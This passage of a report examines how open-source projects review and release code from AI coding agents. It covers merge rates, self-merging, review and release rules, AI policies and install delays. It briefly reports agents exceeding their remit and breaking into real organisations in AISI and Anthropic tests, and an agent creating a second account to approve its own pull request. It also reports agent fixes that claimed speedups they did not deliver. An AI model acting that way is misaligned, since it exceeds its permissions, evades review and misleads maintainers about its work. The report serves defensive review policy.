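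Rates from the two test programmes that published totals are a poor basis for estimating the number of unnoticed cases, because neither rate applies to a coding agent that a developer uses for ordinary work with the usual safeguards in place. In AISI's test, agents acted beyond their remit in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. Anthropic found unauthorised access to real organisations in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. The first rate is nearly 2,000 times the second, largely because AISI had opened the internet connection on purpose, gave its agents a very hard task, and counted a wider range of actions.

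The count of known incidents is still growing. Anthropic disclosed a fourth intrusion by one of its models in September. OpenAI is still reviewing agent activity during training and testing, and AISI is checking its past evaluations for similar behaviour. More cases may well emerge from these reviews, but the number of serious ones could be small, and many undisclosed contributions may be as harmless as Kai Gritun's appeared to be.

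The most useful evidence would come from searches that start with agents' logs instead of complaints. Anthropic's review did this and found intrusions that the affected organisations it reached had missed. A developer could also list every account its agents had opened and every package or pull request they had submitted, then check which are still public. This would give a proper count for that developer's own tests, but it would not cover agents run on private machines without logs. For those, maintainers and registries would still depend on what they can see in the code and the account.

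## Review and release rules that limit exposure

Projects use review and release rules to catch bad code before release, because a maintainer can close a pull request in a few seconds, while recalling released code can take months and usually misses some copies. Every rule takes somebody's time, and most are better at catching problems in a large, visible change than in a one-line dependency entry.

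### How much of agents' work projects merge

Projects merge most of the pull requests that agents open. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) counted merges among the 33,596 pull requests in AIDev's set of projects with more than 100 stars. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) has later figures from 489 Python projects, followed until November 2025. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) also has later figures, from a newer release of AIDev, but only for fixes meant to make software faster.

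| Agent | All pull requests, to July 2025 | Closed pull requests in Python projects, to November 2025 | Closed performance fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 82.6% | 90.0% | 73% |
| Cursor | 65.2% | 53.8% | 42% |
| Claude Code | 59.0% | 75.8% | 73% |
| Devin | 53.8% | 37.8% | 30% |
| GitHub Copilot | 43.0% | 69.4% | 50% |
| All agents | 71.5% | 77.4% | 57% |

The columns do not show a trend over time, because the first counts open pull requests as unmerged, while the other two exclude them. This difference alone could explain much of Copilot's apparent rise from 43.0% to 69.4%.

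A low merge rate is also weak evidence of careful checking. Ehsani and colleagues read 600 unmerged pull requests and found that 228 (38%) had closed without a meaningful response from a person. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) could attribute only 35.7% of 353 rejections to a clear failure by the agent. Another 31.2% had other causes, such as duplicate work, and the rest had no visible reason.

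### Who looks before the merge

In *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, Russo (2026) found that only 39.7% of the AIDev pull requests drew a review or comment from an account other than the author's, and 24.2% received a formal review. Of the pull requests that were merged, 57.7% were merged within six minutes. Those that drew a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours to merge.

People also merge their own work quickly, but less often. In projects that received pull requests from both agents and people, 9.6% of the agents' pull requests were merged within two minutes with no recorded review or comment, compared with 2.9% of people's.

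A developer may check an agent's code before the agent opens the pull request, so a fast merge does not prove that nobody read it. But that developer is often the only person who could have checked it. Among the merged performance fixes that Qi and colleagues studied, the person who launched the agent also merged the fix in 81% of cases for Codex, 84% for Claude Code and 95% for Cursor. Copilot and Devin open pull requests under their own bot accounts, and someone other than the bot merged their fixes in every case where the record shows who did.

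One of these fixes shows what a single reviewer can miss. The owner of wavesurfer.js, a library that draws audio waveforms, merged a 19-line change from Codex four minutes after opening it. The change was supposed to store the spectrogram so that zooming would not recalculate it. The new code compares the audio with a stored copy but never saves that copy, so the program still recalculates the spectrogram when it draws decoded audio.

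Projects also merge most agent code as the agent wrote it. Peralta and colleagues read 364 merged pull requests from projects with at least 500 stars. In 79.1% of them, they found neither a revision prompted by feedback nor a correction made by a reviewer. They found one or the other in 15.4%, and the rest were unclear.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measured code review at 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. The share of merged pull requests with a formal review by another person was typically 8.1 percentage points lower where the researchers could detect AI use. The gap disappeared when they weighted the results by contributor, so a few very productive people may account for it. The review rate for one group, which the paper calls fleet operators, fell from about 50% in early 2024 to under 30%.

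Projects differ a great deal in how they handle agents' pull requests. Russo found that differences between projects accounted for about two-fifths of the variation in how long these pull requests took to close, even after controlling for the agent and the size of the change. Projects also differed more in how they treated agents' pull requests than in how they treated people's. An agent's average merge rate is therefore a poor guide to how closely a particular project will review its work.

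### Trust from a track record

Maintainers accept more contributions from an agent whose work they have merged before. Qi and colleagues sorted performance fixes by how many of the same agent's pull requests the project had already merged.

| Agent's earlier record in the project | Fixes accepted |
|---|---|
| No earlier pull requests | 37% |
| Earlier pull requests, none merged | 31% |
| 1–4 merged | 51% |
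| 5–19 merged | 58% |
| 20 or more merged | 70% |

Maintainers may be learning which agents to trust, but a project that merges nearly everything will also build up long records quickly, even if its maintainers learn nothing. The data fit this second explanation at least as well. Projects that had merged over 90% of their earlier agent pull requests accepted 84% of later ones, while those that had merged 40% or less accepted 33%.

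A merge is also poor proof that a fix worked. Qi and colleagues rebuilt 30 merged fixes and measured the program's speed before and after each change. Eighteen delivered the improvement the agent had claimed, three delivered a smaller one, and nine showed no significant gain or made the program slower. Fourteen of the 30 changed how the program behaved on inputs that its tests did not cover. The researchers chose fixes they could run in isolation, so the proportions may not hold for other fixes.

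A project should be cautious about relaxing its rules after a set number of merges. The company behind an agent can replace the underlying model while the account name stays the same, and the Kai Gritun case showed how quickly an account can collect merges in well-known projects. A better measure would count only changes that another person reviewed and nobody later had to repair.

### Unreviewed merging and later maintenance

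If review catches problems, agent code should need less work afterwards in projects that review more. Xia and Miller tested this on 177 of the projects whose lines they had tracked. For each project, they estimated the agentic maintenance burden, the ratio of how fast agents' lines changed to how fast people's lines changed. They then compared this ratio with six project characteristics, including the share of pull requests merged without review.

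The burden was 1.75 times as high in a project that reviewed nothing as in one that reviewed everything, according to their model. For a difference of 10 percentage points, the multiplier is

$$1.75^{0.1}\approx1.06$$

or about 6% more. The 95% interval for the full difference runs from 1.01 to 3.04, which corresponds to anything from 0.1% to 12% for each 10 points.

This does not show that skipping review causes the extra maintenance. Nobody assigned projects to review more or less, and a team that skips review may also write vaguer tasks for its agents or test less. The six characteristics together explained only 6.0% of the variation between projects. The researchers also picked the six after exploring the same data, which makes a borderline result more likely to arise by chance.

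Another result fits the explanation poorly. Xia and Miller expected projects that changed more test files to have a lower burden, but their published estimate is in the opposite direction (1.90, 0.85–4.26), though not statistically significant. The burden also includes every later change to a line, so some of it is ordinary development rather than repair. The result is a reason to test review rules properly, preferably by changing them in some projects and not in others.

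### What happens when the volume doubles

A review requirement works only if someone has time to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose technology chief asked engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The company came close to its target in April 2026, when it labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

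Each reviewer's load doubled too. Within months of the request, automated tools were reviewing more pull requests than people were. A growing share of the human reviews were approvals without a comment.

The rates of reverts and later fixes stayed flat, which is evidence that quality did not collapse. However, those rates count only problems that someone noticed. Other companies may also see different results, because this one gave its developers unlimited use of commercial AI tools.

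A reviewer who spends five hours a week on ten pull requests has 30 minutes for each. If the number doubles, the reviewer must either work ten hours or cut each review to 15 minutes. The added pull requests at the company were also larger, so 15 minutes would cover a smaller part of each.

In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, and between 13% and 23% let it produce review comments on its own. Interviews suggested that developers may have turned to AI review because the number of pull requests was growing. AI can review every change, but it may miss the same problems as the agent that wrote the code, particularly if both use the same model.

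Maintainers have limited time, so they have to decide which changes most need a person's attention. The rules below are different ways of deciding this.

### Approval by a second person

The simplest rule requires someone other than the person who launched the agent to approve the change. This would end most of the self-merges that Qi and colleagues found, and a second reader might have noticed that the wavesurfer.js fix stored nothing.

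The rule is easy to misconfigure. A setting that only requires approval from an account other than the author's works for Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, which open pull requests under the developer's account. With Copilot or Devin, the author is a bot, so the person who launched it may count as an independent reviewer unless the hosting service excludes them. Russo could not identify who had launched the agent for 81% of Devin's pull requests.

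The approval should also come from a person the project already trusts. In the myNetwork case, the supporting review came from a second account that the same agent had created. A project that turns on GitHub's automated approvals should decide whether they count towards this rule. The rule doesn't cover code that developers push straight to the main branch, as users of Claude Code often do, so the project also has to block direct pushes.

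The main drawback is delay, which affects some projects more than others. A company can usually find a second engineer, although at the company that He, Agarwal and colleagues studied, that engineer might have approved the change without comment. Many small public projects have only one maintainer. That person could wait a day and reread the agent's change before merging it, which is weaker than a second opinion but better than merging after four minutes.

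### Named owners for sensitive files

A project can instead reserve its strictest review for the files where a bad change could do the most damage. On GitHub, a file called CODEOWNERS assigns parts of the repository to particular people, and the project can require their approval for any change to those parts. In the log parser example, the maintainer could have merged the parser on their own but would have needed the owner's approval for the new dependency and the build workflow.

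These files do not seem to get extra attention by default. Ehsani and colleagues found that projects merged 79% of agents' pull requests whose main task was continuous integration (automatic building and testing), compared with 64% of bug fixes. Maintainers are more careful when a change is openly about security. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* reports that such changes made up about 4% of agents' pull requests, and that projects merged them less often and took longer to decide on them. A new workflow can affect security just as much, even if there is no mention of security in the pull request.

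Older research on code changes written by people supports choosing reviewers by expertise. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) cites a study in which modules had more defects after release when more of their reviewers lacked experience with them. Reviewers also have to know the project to name existing code outside the change they are reviewing. Farrag found that 6.5% of 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests did this, which is probably an underestimate.

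This rule adds fairly little review work, since only about 7% of agents' pull requests in the earlier study of build and deployment configuration touched such files. However, the owner can become a bottleneck, and a project needs at least two owners per file to cover holidays and departures.

The list of files that require a code owner's approval should include manifests, lockfiles, workflows and instruction files such as AGENTS.md. It should also include CODEOWNERS itself, because an agent that can edit that file can remove the owner. The approval rule still doesn't cover dangerous changes in ordinary source files, or later changes made elsewhere, such as when an outsider moves the tag of an action that the owner approved months ago.

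### Limits on size and number

Large changes are hard to review. Farrag cites research showing that the share of useful review comments falls as a change touches more files. Among the performance fixes, the median merged change had 90 lines, compared with 159 for the median rejected change. Ehsani and colleagues found only a small difference in size between merged and unmerged pull requests, but one maintainer they quote complained that an agent's change was "a LOT to review".

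A 400-line limit would have stopped the 8,770-line contribution to a media player described earlier. It would have let through everything in the log parser example, about 221 lines, and the faulty 19-line fix to wavesurfer.js. A size limit makes careful review possible but doesn't ensure that anyone does it.

An agent can also get around the limit with almost no effort by splitting a change of 2,000 lines into five pull requests. Reviewers then read the same amount of code with less sense of how it fits together. Some projects therefore cap the number of pull requests too. A cap of three open requests would leave two of those five waiting, but it would not have affected Kai Gritun, which sent most projects only one pull request.

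The limit needs exceptions for generated files and lockfiles, since a small update can change thousands of lines in them, but exempting these files also makes it easier to hide harmful code there. A safer exception is to have the project's own build system regenerate the file and reject the pull request if the result differs from the submitted version.

### Provenance at merge

A project can refuse to merge a change unless it records which agent made it and who launched that agent. If an owner later revokes the agent's access, these records save time because the owner can use them to list the agent's contributions instead of reconstructing the list from traces, though they don't improve the code itself.

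Projects differ on whether and how contributors must disclose AI use. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) examined 281 policies on AI contributions and found that 48.8% required disclosure. Some projects ask for an "Assisted-by" trailer, while others forbid the "Co-authored-by" trailer that some agents add automatically.

The pull request description accounts for 64.7% of the places these policies name for the disclosure, and the commit message for 26.7%. Cloning a repository does not copy the description, and a squash merge can drop a trailer from the commit message, so the log library's owner should ask for the disclosure in both places to make the code easier to trace.

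The disclosure check takes an honest contributor almost no effort, but a dishonest one can still evade it. A project that treats every disclosed change with suspicion may encourage evasion, so it helps to keep the duty to disclose separate from the decision to accept a change.

### Separate release rights

A project can give the power to merge code and the power to publish releases to different people. The agent and the person who launched it might be able to merge code into the main branch but not create a release tag or use the registry token. Someone else would then review the changes since the last version before users receive them.

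Separating merging from release also gives the project time to notice mistakes. Suppose a bad change enters the main branch at a random moment and a developer fixes it one day later. Users always receive the fault if the project publishes after every merge, but only one time in seven if it publishes once a week. Under either schedule, users would receive a fault that lasts 42 days, like the undefined variable that Devin added to Firecrawl.

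If the second person checks only the version number and the release notes, the check delays the release but adds little protection. That person could do a useful check in a few minutes with a list of agent-attributed changes and of all changes to dependencies and workflows.

The project must also apply the rule to its automated jobs. In the log parser example, the agent's own workflow publishes the package whenever a maintainer adds a tag, so the workflow should receive the token only after the release manager approves that run. Urgent fixes will take longer unless the project names a deputy who can also approve runs.

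### Bans and requirements for human involvement

Some projects refuse agents, and others accept them only under a person's supervision. In February 2026, matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, refused an agent's contribution. The Rust compiler team has let reviewers reject burdensome pull requests outright. Such cases have given the impression that open source is turning against AI.

The written policies are more permissive. Of the 281 that Hora and colleagues examined, 83.3% permit or encourage AI in code contributions and 14.9% forbid it. But 67.3% require a high level of human involvement, such as reviewing, understanding or testing the change, and 43.4% hold the human contributor accountable for it. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026), the team's earlier study of 118 policies, found that 78% allowed AI. The two samples differ too much for the increase to show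 that projects are becoming more permissive.

Most popular projects still seem to have no policy. Hora and colleagues found a policy in 245 of the 2,000 most popular GitHub repositories they searched, or about 12%. Of the 92 dedicated policy files they tracked, 84 date from 2026. Russo found that only 7 of 316 projects had a stated rule on agents in force during the period to July 2025.

The policies also describe what happens to people who ignore them. Hora and colleagues counted 188 countermeasures against low-quality AI contributions. Of these, 48.4% involved closing pull requests aggressively, 20.8% involved banning or blocking users, and 13.8% involved prohibiting fully autonomous agents. The main benefit of these measures may be that they save reviewers time on obvious cases.

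A ban is much less effective against an agent that does not identify itself on GitHub, such as Kai Gritun or the agent in AISI's test. The ban would have applied to both agents, but the maintainers would have had no obvious reason to invoke it.

Rules that apply only to strangers also miss most of the code agents contribute. In the projects Russo studied, owners or members launched 43.8% of agents' pull requests, and collaborators or earlier contributors launched another 32.1%. People with no formal connection to the project launched only 3.7%, though it is unknown who launched about a fifth. A project that wants to limit its exposure therefore has to apply its rules to its own maintainers.

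A complete ban on agent contributions keeps out useful fixes along with bad ones. Requiring human involvement lets the useful fixes in, but a maintainer can rarely check whether a contributor understood the code. Asking the contributor to explain one design decision is a quick test, although an agent could write a convincing answer.

### Waiting before adopting a release

Downstream users can protect themselves without relying on any of these rules. They can wait a set number of days after a new version is published before installing it. If someone finds a fault during that time and the maintainers withdraw the version, users who waited never install it.

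Suppose a fault comes to light T days after release and the maintainers publish a fix the same day. A user who installs every version immediately runs the faulty code for T days. For a user who waits w days before every update, the exposure is

$$E(w)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } T\le w\\ T & \text{if } T>w\end{cases}$$

The second line holds because a wait of w days delays the fix as well as the faulty version. In the recall example, version 2.4.0 of the log library came out on day 30 and the owner learned of the flaw on day 95. A user who updates immediately is exposed from day 30 to day 95. A user with a 14-day wait is exposed from day 44 to day 109, which is also 65 days. The last 14 days are more dangerous because attackers can learn of the flaw from the advisory.

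Users who wait are therefore exposed only if people take longer than the wait to find the fault. Users have to exempt security fixes from the wait to keep this benefit without the added danger. With that exemption, the user in the example would install the fix on day 95 and be exposed for 51 days.

A hypothetical example shows how to choose the length of the wait. In one year, a company takes in 1,000 new releases, five of which are malicious or seriously broken. People discover three of the five within a day, one after five days and one after 65 days. Another 20 releases fix vulnerabilities that affect the company. If the company applies the same wait to every release, the results are as follows.

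| Wait | Faulty releases installed | Extra days with a known vulnerability, all 20 fixes together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0 |
| 1 day | 2 | 20 |
| 7 days | 1 | 140 |
| 30 days | 1 | 600 |
| 90 days | 0 | 1,800 |

Waiting one day prevents three of the five installations with little downside. Extending the wait from one day to seven prevents one more but adds 120 vulnerable days. If a break-in does as much harm as a faulty release, the seven-day wait is better only if the daily chance of a break-in through each known vulnerability is below 1 in 120, or about 0.8%. Extending the wait from seven days to 30 adds 460 vulnerable days and prevents no more installations.

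How long to wait therefore depends on how quickly people find real faults. The cases already described give a rough idea of this, though the times for the three corrections below run from the commit to the fix rather than from a release.

| Case | Time until removal or correction | Would a 7-day wait have been long enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious package from Anthropic's test on PyPI | About an hour | Yes |
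| First 500 malicious packages on RubyGems | About two days | Yes |
| Unused variable in Stirling-PDF | One day | Yes |
| Undefined constant in librealsense | Over three weeks | No |
| Undefined variable in Firecrawl | 42 days | No |
| Malicious imitation of BoltDB on the Go mirror | Years | No |

Short waits seem to work best against malware that registries can recognise automatically. Ordinary mistakes can take much longer to find. Xia and Miller found that bug fixes to both agent and human lines accumulated fastest in the first few weeks after a merge, so a wait of two or three weeks would avoid more of these bugs than a wait of two or three days. The cases in the table probably make detection look faster than it is, because they exclude faults that nobody has found yet.

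Waiting to install a new release also works partly because other users install it sooner. A registry can scan a package for malware before anyone installs it, so its checks work just as well if every user waits a week. But if a parser crashes on an unusual log file, somebody usually has to run it on such a file to discover the fault. If all users waited a week, they would find many faults of this kind about a week later. Projects with good tests can help by trying new releases immediately in an isolated environment without any credentials.

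The waiting rule has to cover indirect dependencies too, since most installed packages are indirect dependencies. The wait should start when each file is uploaded rather than on the release date. PyPI lets owners add files to a release for 14 days, so an attacker with a stolen token could add a malicious file on day 10, when a seven-day wait counted from the release date would already be over. The user's tool should skip the wait for a security fix only when that version is listed in an independent advisory as the one that fixes the problem, because an attacker can easily describe malware as an urgent fix.
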